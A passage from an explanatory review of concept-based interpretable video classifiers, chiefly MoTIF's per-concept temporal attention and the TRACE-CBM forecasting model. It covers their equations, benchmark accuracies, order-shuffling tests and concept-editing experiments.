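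| Phrases from GPT-5.4 | 2.27 | 1.86 |

People rated the right pose sequence no higher than a random one. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the movements were simple and repetitive, such as sitting down and standing up, so the stick figures looked alike. The clips also included hands moving objects and two people interacting, and pose sequences are poorly suited to both.

The rating probably fell from 4.3 to 2.5 mainly because of the choice of videos, but DANCE was also the group's new method in the first study and the one it wanted to improve on in the second. Neither rating should therefore be taken as a general measure of how understandable pose sequences are. The later study's random control is more informative because it tests whether people can connect a particular picture with a particular movement. If they can't tell "sitting down" from "standing up" in the stick figures, the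 explanation doesn't help them, even if the unit is accurate.

### Playing the video backwards

Both pose papers reverse a video to test whether the order of events matters. PCBEAR recognised a "clean and jerk", in which a weightlifter raises a barbell overhead, but classified the reversed video as a squat. DANCE recognised a full-body bow but classified the reversed video as a burpee, an exercise that includes getting up from the floor. Its main concepts for the reversed video showed figures standing up.

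These examples show that the models can respond to direction, but each is a single video. A clean and jerk played backwards also has no correct answer, so it is hard to say whether "squat" is a success. The change may also come from the backbone, because VideoMAE's features depend on the order of frames, and a black-box model using those features might change its answer in the same way.

A better test uses many videos whose reversed versions have a known answer. Lee and colleagues did this for TraCE with 572 videos of things moving left, right, up or down. The model named the opposite of the original direction for 79.2% of the reversed videos, close to its 81.1% accuracy on the originals. After reversal, however, it was right for 94% of the downward movements but only 56% of the upward ones.

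The researchers also tested whether the movement concepts were responsible for the predictions. They assigned each concept a direction, from the start to the end of its medoid path. In 67.5% of the videos, the most active concept pointed in the true direction, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing concepts that pointed in the true direction lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%, while removing the same number that pointed the opposite way left it slightly higher, at 82.2%. This is much stronger evidence than a reversed bow, but it covers only paths of points and simple directions. There is no comparable result for pose sequences.

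Even a model that passes such a test may not represent the order of longer events. PCBEAR and DANCE record the order of poses within a sequence, but their labels indicate only which sequences occur somewhere in the video. So, as with pooled scores, a video of someone crouching and then standing up gets the same labels as one with the two movements in the opposite order.

The backbone processes the whole clip, so the scores might still differ between the two videos, but the training labels don't require them to, and the explanation would not show the difference. Longer sequences could contain both movements, but the concepts would then describe entire actions. The alternative is to score the concepts separately in each window and keep the scores in order, as Yoshiyama and colleagues do with concepts written as phrases.

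## How can each concept be followed through time?

DANCE and TraCE score each concept once per video, so their explanations can't show when a movement happened. MoTIF, the model in *Concepts in Motion*, scores every concept in every window of the video and processes each concept's scores over time separately until the read-out. For a film clip of someone shooting a bow, a user can see that "bow" was the strongest concept throughout, while the second strongest was "mount" in one window and "shoot" in another.

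### Building the tracks

MoTIF usually cuts a video into windows of 16 frames, but uses 8 frames for HMDB51 and 32 for Breakfast. The training videos then average about 12 windows in HMDB51 and 65 in Breakfast.

The vision-language model Qwen3 generates the concepts by listing the objects and actions it detects in windows from up to five training videos per class. A filter then removes near-duplicates, which leaves roughly 200 to 350 phrases for Breakfast and about 2,000 for Something-Something V2. One workshop version of *Concepts in Motion* described this procedure as unsupervised, but the abstract of another calls it class-conditioned, which is more accurate because Qwen3 also receives the class name.

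The score x_tc of concept c in window t is the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and the window's vector. If the backbone is CLIP, one randomly chosen frame represents the whole window, so "pushing" and "pulling" get different scores only if they look different in a single frame. Perception Encoder, the backbone in the best MoTIF models, combines up to eight frames per window.

### Attention on one track at a time

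An ordinary transformer mixes all the concepts when it combines information from different windows. MoTIF instead runs attention separately on each track. Every concept has three learned numbers, θ_c, κ_c and ν_c, which multiply its scores to give a query, a key and a value:

q_tc = θ_c x_tc,  k_tc = κ_c x_tc,  v_tc = ν_c x_tc

The attention weight that window t gives to window u for concept c is

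a_c(t, u) = e^(q_tc k_uc) / Σ_r e^(q_tc k_rc)

and the refined score is the weighted sum of the values:

h_tc = Σ_u a_c(t, u) v_uc

No other concept appears in these formulas, so the refined "bow" track depends only on the original "bow" track. The researchers call this diagonal attention because a table showing which concepts influence which would have entries only on its diagonal.

Suppose a video has two windows, a concept scores 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and all three learned numbers are 1. The second window gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 and itself 0.73, so its refined score is 0.73. The first window weights both equally and gets 0.5. Attention has spread the concept into a window where it was absent. In a Breakfast video of someone making a sandwich, the evidence for "bagel" in many windows came from the same few moments. A high refined score means that the concept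 is important to the model's output at that point, but the bagel may have been visible at another time.

These steps alone would ignore the order of events. If the concept scored 1 first and 0 second, the refined scores would be 0.73 and 0.5, the same two numbers in reverse order. With any number of windows and concepts, rearranging the windows only rearranges the refined scores. The pooling step that follows gives the same result in any order, so the model would confuse sitting down with standing up, just as averaging does.

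MoTIF therefore also uses position codes, fixed sine waves that mark each window's place in the sequence. For example, if the codes add 0 to the first window's score and 0.5 to the second's, the scores 0 and 1 become 0 and 1.5, while 1 and 0 become 1 and 0.5. The two orders no longer contain the same numbers.

The tracks are not quite independent. When the researchers added 0.1 to one concept's scores in videos from Something-Something V2, the other tracks each changed by 0.14% as much, on average. Normalisation is the likely cause. If a step subtracts the average over 1,000 concepts, raising one concept by 0.1 lowers each of the others by 0.0001, or 0.1% as much. The effect on any one concept is negligible, but across 2,000 concepts the changes would add up to nearly three times the change in the edited concept. Many of them probably cancel out in a class score.

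### From tracks to an answer

MoTIF next gives each concept its own scale γ_c and shift δ_c, and makes the result positive with the softplus function, log(1 + e^x):

z_tc = softplus(γ_c h_tc + δ_c)

A linear read-out then scores every class in every window. For class i,

s_ti = Σ_c W_ic z_tc + b_i

Training penalises the absolute size of the weights and of the concept scores, so few of either are large. On most datasets it also sets negative weights to zero, so explanations contain no reasons that begin with "not". It keeps negative weights on Something-Something V2, where the researchers found that the model needed negative evidence to separate similar actions.

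The last step pools the window scores into one score for the whole video, using a formula called log-sum-exp:

S_i = τ log Σ_t e^(s_ti / τ)

The temperature τ sets how much the highest window dominates. A low temperature gives nearly the maximum, and a high one ranks the classes almost as the average would. The same calculation gives each window a time weight:

π_ti = e^(s_ti / τ) / Σ_u e^(s_ui / τ)

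Suppose a class scores 2, 0 and 0 in three windows. At a temperature of 1, the value used throughout the main experiments, the pooled score is log(e² + 1 + 1) = 2.24, and the time weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The contribution of concept c to class i in window t is W_ic z_tc, as in an image model. MoTIF explains the whole video by averaging each concept's contributions over the windows, using the time weights. The user gets a list of concepts for the whole video, a list for each window and an attention map for each track.

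Unlike in an image model, the global contributions don't add up to the class score. In the example, the weighted average of the window scores is 0.79 × 2 = 1.57, but the pooled score is 2.24. The remaining 0.67 is the entropy of the time weights, which isn't attributed to any concept and is larger when the evidence is spread over more windows.

The time weights also depend on the temperature τ, which the researchers present as a setting the user can adjust. With the same window scores, a temperature of 0.5 would give the first window a weight of 0.96, and a temperature of 2 would give it 0.58. The researchers found that accuracy changed little across the temperatures they tried, so two equally accurate models could give different impressions of how decisive a moment was.

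A brief event also needs a higher score to decide the answer in a longer video. At a temperature of 1, if one window scores 2 and 64 others score 0, the high window gets a weight of only 0.10. To get half the total weight, it would have to score 4.16 (the natural logarithm of 64) above the others.

### How accurate is MoTIF?

All the models in the table use Perception Encoder G/14, the largest backbone the researchers tried, except VideoMAE V2, a black-box video network with a different backbone. The model in the second row averages over the windows before its linear read-out. In the "limited mixing" variant, concepts in the same window can influence each other slightly.

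| Model | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only, no training | 47.4% | 60.7% | 74.6% | 2.2% |
| Averaged concepts | 75.8% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% |
| MoTIF | 87.5% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 40.4% |
| MoTIF, limited mixing | 87.3% | 82.1% | 98.4% | 41.9% |
| VideoMAE V2 | | 88.1% | 99.6% | 76.8% |

Keeping the windows apart helps most on Breakfast, whose videos are long and have many steps. Results there vary a lot across the four standard data splits, but with a smaller backbone and a different concept list, MoTIF beat averaging on all four, by 6 to 16 points. On UCF101, averaging already works almost perfectly.

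On Breakfast, MoTIF also beats two older black-box models, which reached 59.1% and 62.0%. Averaged concepts beat them too, so the gain comes mainly from better backbones.

On Something-Something V2, MoTIF is 36 points behind VideoMAE V2. Part of this gap may be due to MoTIF's frozen features, which come from a model trained to match videos with text and may carry little information about direction. Testing a black-box model on the same features would help to separate their effect from that of the concepts. Yoshiyama and colleagues made such a comparison for their own window-based model. With features from Perception Encoder, their black box reached 90.7% on the cooking videos and the concept model 89.5%. On videos of household activities, the figures were 94.3% and 93.5%. But in both datasets, much of the answer can be inferred from objects, so using concepts could lower accuracy more where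 movement matters more.

The comparison with DANCE also depends on the backbone. With G/14, MoTIF scores 98.0% on UCF101 and 89.9% on HAA-100, while DANCE scores 87.5% and 70.7%. The DANCE scores come from its own paper, which used a different video network. With CLIP's small ViT-B/32 backbone, MoTIF leads DANCE by only one point on UCF101 and trails it by 9 points on HAA-100. The averaged-concept model with G/14 also beats DANCE by 10 points on UCF101, although it doesn't follow anything through time. These results therefore don't show whether phrases tracked over windows are better concepts than poses.

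### Does the order of the windows matter?

The researchers first tested MoTIF on artificial sequences that can be classified only by the order of their frames. In the five classes, values rise, fall, dip and recover, peak and decline, or oscillate. Each frame is a vector of 1,024 numbers, of which 30% follow the pattern and the rest are noise. The concepts are 37 typical curves instead of phrases.

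They then shuffled the windows of real test videos. The table shows these results alongside the accuracy of averaged concepts on the same splits. All results use the L/14 version of Perception Encoder and a shorter list of concepts written by GPT-5. The ranges cover several random shuffles.

| Dataset | Averaged concepts | MoTIF | MoTIF, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 35.5% | 87.0% | 21.1% |
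| Breakfast | 81.0% | 87.3% | 85.2–86.6% |
| HMDB51 | 74.0% | 79.9% | 77.1–78.5% |
| UCF101 | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.5–94.6% |
| Something-Something V2 | 25.5% | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |

On the artificial sequences, shuffling lowers MoTIF's accuracy to 20%, the same as guessing, so the model can learn to use order when nothing else identifies the class. On real videos, shuffling lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points, so most of the model's correct answers must depend on which concepts appear.

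Window order also explains little of MoTIF's advantage on Breakfast. MoTIF beats averaging by 6.3 points, and still beats it by 4 to 6 points when its windows are shuffled. The lead that remains after shuffling presumably comes from the softplus and pooling steps, which give windows with strong evidence more weight than an average does. On Something-Something V2, more than half of the 4.5-point lead depends on order.

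Shuffling is an imperfect measure of how much order matters. It keeps the frames inside each window in order, so any movement the backbone detects there survives. Short clips also have few windows, and with three windows, one shuffle in six leaves the order unchanged. Both effects would make order look less important than it is. However, MoTIF was trained only on ordered videos, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar sequences. Retraining it on shuffled videos would show how well it can perform without order.

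The small drop on Something-Something V2 is hard to interpret because MoTIF is wrong 70% of the time there, which leaves its accuracy little room to fall. The drop of about 3 points is a tenth of its accuracy, compared with at most a fortieth on Breakfast. Direction matters for many of the actions in Something-Something V2, so it is more likely that MoTIF fails to detect much of the relevant movement than that the order is unimportant.

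### What separate tracks cost

Many actions depend on relations between concepts, such as a hand closing before a cup rises. With separate tracks, attention can't check that order directly. The position codes help only indirectly, by letting the read-out add evidence that the hand closed early to evidence that the cup rose late.

Replacing the separate attention with ordinary attention raised accuracy on Something-Something V2 by up to 10.1 points but made the concept names unreliable. In the clip of the bow, the strongest concepts with ordinary attention were "frown" and "face", and all the others were close to zero. Once attention mixes the concepts, the unit called "frown" can carry information about any of them, including the bow. Leakage causes the same problem in image models.

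As a compromise, the variant with limited mixing lets concepts attend to each other within each window, but multiplies the result by 0.1 before adding it to the original scores. A change in one concept then shifts each of the others by 6.82% as much, compared with 0.14% in the standard model. On Something-Something V2, limited mixing gained 5.1 points with the GPT-5 list and L/14, but only 1.5 points with the Qwen3 concepts and G/14. Perhaps a longer list already contains phrases for some of the combinations that mixing would otherwise supply.

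Separate tracks also use much more memory, because every concept needs its own table of attention between all pairs of windows. For C concepts and T windows, the tables have C × T² entries in total, so doubling the length of a video quadruples the number of entries. An ordinary transformer needs only one table for each of its few attention heads. With one CLIP backbone, training on Breakfast used 10.6 gigabytes with separate tracks and 0.7 without, while training on the shorter HMDB51 clips used 1.7 and 0.5 gigabytes. Training is still fast once the features have been stored, at about four seconds per pass through the Breakfast data, but an hour-long recording would need much more memory and time.

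Users are also limited to one window length for all events. A long window may combine several actions in one score, while a short one may split an action. The researchers found that the best length depended on the dataset and the backbone. They suggest using windows of several lengths as a future improvement.

### Do people find the explanations useful?

The researchers asked eight people who had not worked on the paper to compare two kinds of explanation for the same prediction. One listed eight concepts for the whole video. The other listed four of these and four concepts from a particular window. Three people judged each of 24 pairs, which gave 72 ratings. They preferred the explanation that included concepts from the window in 55.6% of the ratings and the one for the whole video in 23.6%, and were undecided in the rest.

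The preference is probably real, but the study is small, and people said only which explanation they found more useful. Nobody measured whether local concepts helped them predict the model's behaviour or notice its mistakes. The studies of image models found that people can like an explanation without making better decisions.

Local explanations also add less for short clips. On UCF101, a window's four strongest concepts overlapped with the video's four strongest by 92% on average. The overlap was 82% on Something-Something V2 and 67% on Breakfast, where different windows often show different steps.

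The researchers used a language model to compare explanations from separate tracks with those from ordinary attention. In 400 cases where both versions predicted the same class, it picked the explanation from separate tracks 67.3% of the time and the one from ordinary attention 17.3%. This test can show whether a list of concepts sounds reasonable for the action, but not whether the model used them. The design itself is a better argument for separate tracks, because after the backbone a bow has almost no way to affect the score for "frown".

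### Editing one moment or the whole video

A user can correct a concept in every window (a global edit) or in only one (a local edit). The researchers tested both kinds of edit, made by hand, on 30 misclassified videos from each of two datasets. In every video chosen, the correct class was among the model's top five predictions. The table gives the share of errors corrected.

| Edits | Breakfast, global | Breakfast, local | HMDB51, global | HMDB51, local |
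|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 10% | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 83% | 30% |

On an average Breakfast video, four global edits overwrite about 260 scores, while four local edits overwrite four. Pooling adds to the difference. If 65 windows have equal scores for a class, raising all of them by 1 raises the pooled score by 1, but raising one of them by 1 raises the pooled score by only 0.03.

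These success rates are also optimistic because the researchers knew the right answer and selected errors that the model had nearly avoided. With 30 videos per dataset, most of the percentages are uncertain by 7 points or more.

Editing concept scores can show which concept contributed to an error, and when. MoTIF classified a video of someone applying lipstick as shaving a beard, partly because the concept "barber chair" had a high score for a seated person. Setting that score to zero corrected the answer. In another video, MoTIF wrongly predicted that someone was only pretending to scoop something up. The error came from the concept "pouring" in the first window, and removing the concept from that window alone corrected the prediction. This would not have been possible in an image-style model that gives each concept one score for the whole video.

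The researchers also removed correct evidence to see how much the model depended on it. When they set the four most influential concepts to zero throughout a Breakfast video, only 3% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 91% when they removed four random concepts. When they removed the four most influential windows, 73% stayed the same. The predictions therefore depend heavily on a few concepts but usually not on a few moments, which fits the small effect of local edits.

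### When the concept list is the weak point

A better list of concepts can improve accuracy as much as keeping the windows separate. On Something-Something V2 with the L/14 backbone, replacing GPT-5's list with phrases Qwen3 wrote from the videos raised MoTIF's accuracy from 30.0% to 37.3%. Averaging the concepts across windows would have given 31.3% with the Qwen3 list. On Breakfast, changing the list made almost no difference.

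Part of the gain may come from the number of concepts, since GPT-5's list had 284 and Qwen3's had roughly 2,000. A longer list can carry more of the backbone's information even if the names mean little, as lists of random words did for images. The type of concept also matters. Action phrases alone gave 36.4% and object phrases alone gave 33.8%, as expected on a dataset about what people do with objects.

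Some of the phrases are nearly the same as the class names. The researchers checked how often the top concept in an explanation closely resembled a class name. Depending on the backbone, it did in 28% to 66% of the explanations on Breakfast and 77% to 90% on HMDB51. Telling a user that a video shows "kick" because the concept "kick" scores high explains very little.

They then removed every Qwen3 phrase that was too similar to a class name and retrained the models. MoTIF still beat averaged concepts by 12.8 points on Breakfast and 4.0 on HMDB51, but fell 0.6 points behind on UCF101. The paper concludes that most of the gains remain, which is fair for Breakfast. But on Something-Something V2 the lead shrank from 6.0 to 3.2 points, so nearly half of it seems to have depended on phrases that resembled class names.

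The concept list can also be independent of the dataset. Yoshiyama and colleagues asked a language model for more than a thousand actions and ingredients related to cooking, without showing it any descriptions of the videos. With this generic list, their model recognised 86.6% of the recipes, compared with 89.5% when the concepts came from descriptions of the training videos. They also found that whole sentences, verb phrases, and simple objects and actions worked about equally well as concepts, provided the model kept enough of the best-matching ones in each window.

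### Letting the concepts interact

The model of Yoshiyama and colleagues, from October 2026, starts with separate concept tracks like MoTIF's but mixes them immediately. A linear layer compresses thousands of concept scores per window into 512 unnamed numbers, which an ordinary transformer then processes, so only the input is readable.

To find out which concepts mattered, the researchers therefore set one concept to zero in every window and measure how much the probability of the right class falls:

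importance of c = p(y | all scores) − p(y | scores without c)

This can reveal the cause of an error. In one example, the model mistook a video of bulgogi for galbi, another Korean beef dish. The five most important concepts all had negative values. They described galbi or short ribs, so removing any of them made the right answer more likely.

The method underestimates concepts that overlap. If two phrases describe the same step, removing one leaves the other in place, so both look unimportant even if the model depends on that step. This may have happened with miso soup, where the two most important concepts both described dissolving miso in the soup, and the highest importance was only 0.007, compared with 0.06 for a video of spaghetti and meatballs. The researchers suggest instead that the evidence for miso soup is spread over several steps. An exact contribution from a linear read-out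 doesn't have this problem, though overlapping concepts can still split their weight arbitrarily.

Knab and colleagues took a middle course in November 2026 with TRACE-CBM, which is unrelated to TraCE despite the name. Concepts can influence each other, but only through a limited number of links between named concepts. The model first turns each of 128 concept scores into a value between 0 and 1. It then updates the value r_tj of concept j in window t:

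new r_tj = σ(logit(r_tj) + g_j · m_tj)

m_tj = Σ_i A_ij r_ti + a_j r_(t−1)j + Σ_i B_ij r_(t−1)i

The three parts of m_tj are messages from other concepts in the same window, from the same concept one window earlier, and from other concepts one window earlier. The learned number g_j sets how strongly these messages affect concept j. If concept j has a value of 0.5, g_j is 1, and the only message comes from a concept with a value of 0.5 through a link of weight 2, then the message is 1 and concept j rises to σ(1) = 0.73. Each concept keeps only its 20 strongest links from other concepts in the same window and its 20 strongest from other concepts one window earlier.

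In principle, a user can follow these links, for example from a concept in one window to a different concept in the next, which separate tracks don't allow. The five strongest influences on a predicted concept made up at least 75% of the total influence, compared with 15% to 17% in a version without the restriction. The sparse links did not reliably reduce accuracy. A version with dense connections and the same number of parameters was 3 points better on one dataset and slightly worse on two.

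When Knab and colleagues retrained the model from a different random start, however, it learned mostly different links, though those that recurred usually kept their sign. Reversing the strongest links one at a time had almost no effect on the predictions. The links are therefore weak evidence about how activities unfold, and any single link explains little about how even one model makes its predictions.

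### Following concepts into the future

TRACE-CBM also uses its links to predict the concept values in later windows. A shared linear read-out turns both the observed and the predicted values into activities. The table shows TRACE-CBM's accuracy three windows ahead on Breakfast, on MPII Cooking 2 (another set of cooking videos) and on BARISTA, a set of first-person videos with activities such as adding coffee. Here the Breakfast labels name the current step, not the whole meal. The second row shows results for a simpler version that copies the last observed concept values forward, and the third shows results for repeating the last true activity.

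| Forecast | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-CBM | 67.4% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Copy the last concept values | 66.0% | 42.9% | 38.2% |
| Repeat the last true activity | 62.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |

Predicting how the concepts change added at most 1.4 points over assuming that they stay the same. On two of the datasets, repeating the last activity was far more accurate than TRACE-CBM. That baseline has the advantage of receiving the true label, while TRACE-CBM has to recognise the current activity itself, which it does only about half the time on those datasets. On BARISTA, the right answer is "no labelled activity" in 64.7% of windows, so a model that always gave this answer would come within 3 points of TRACE-CBM.

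Knab and colleagues reply that their model learns to predict changes of activity, which repeating the previous activity cannot do. But on windows where the activity had changed, their model was right only 16% to 21% of the time. The better of two black-box models using the same features was right 18% to 31% of the time.

More distinctively, an edit carries forward. If a user lowers the score for "coffee grinder" in the last observed window, the change passes through the links into the predicted windows. In one BARISTA example, this changed the forecast from adding coffee to no labelled activity. Five concept edits corrected 26% to 34% of the initially wrong forecasts tested and did not make any of the correct ones wrong.

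Those edits used the true future concept scores, and the researchers used the right answer to rank them. When a vision-language model chose edits without that information, it corrected 10% to 13% of the wrong forecasts but lowered the average probability of the right activity on all three datasets. When it was given the right answer and the effect of each possible edit, it corrected 58% to 76% by editing one concept at a time. So the model responds to corrections, but someone watching live video would have to choose them without knowing what comes next.
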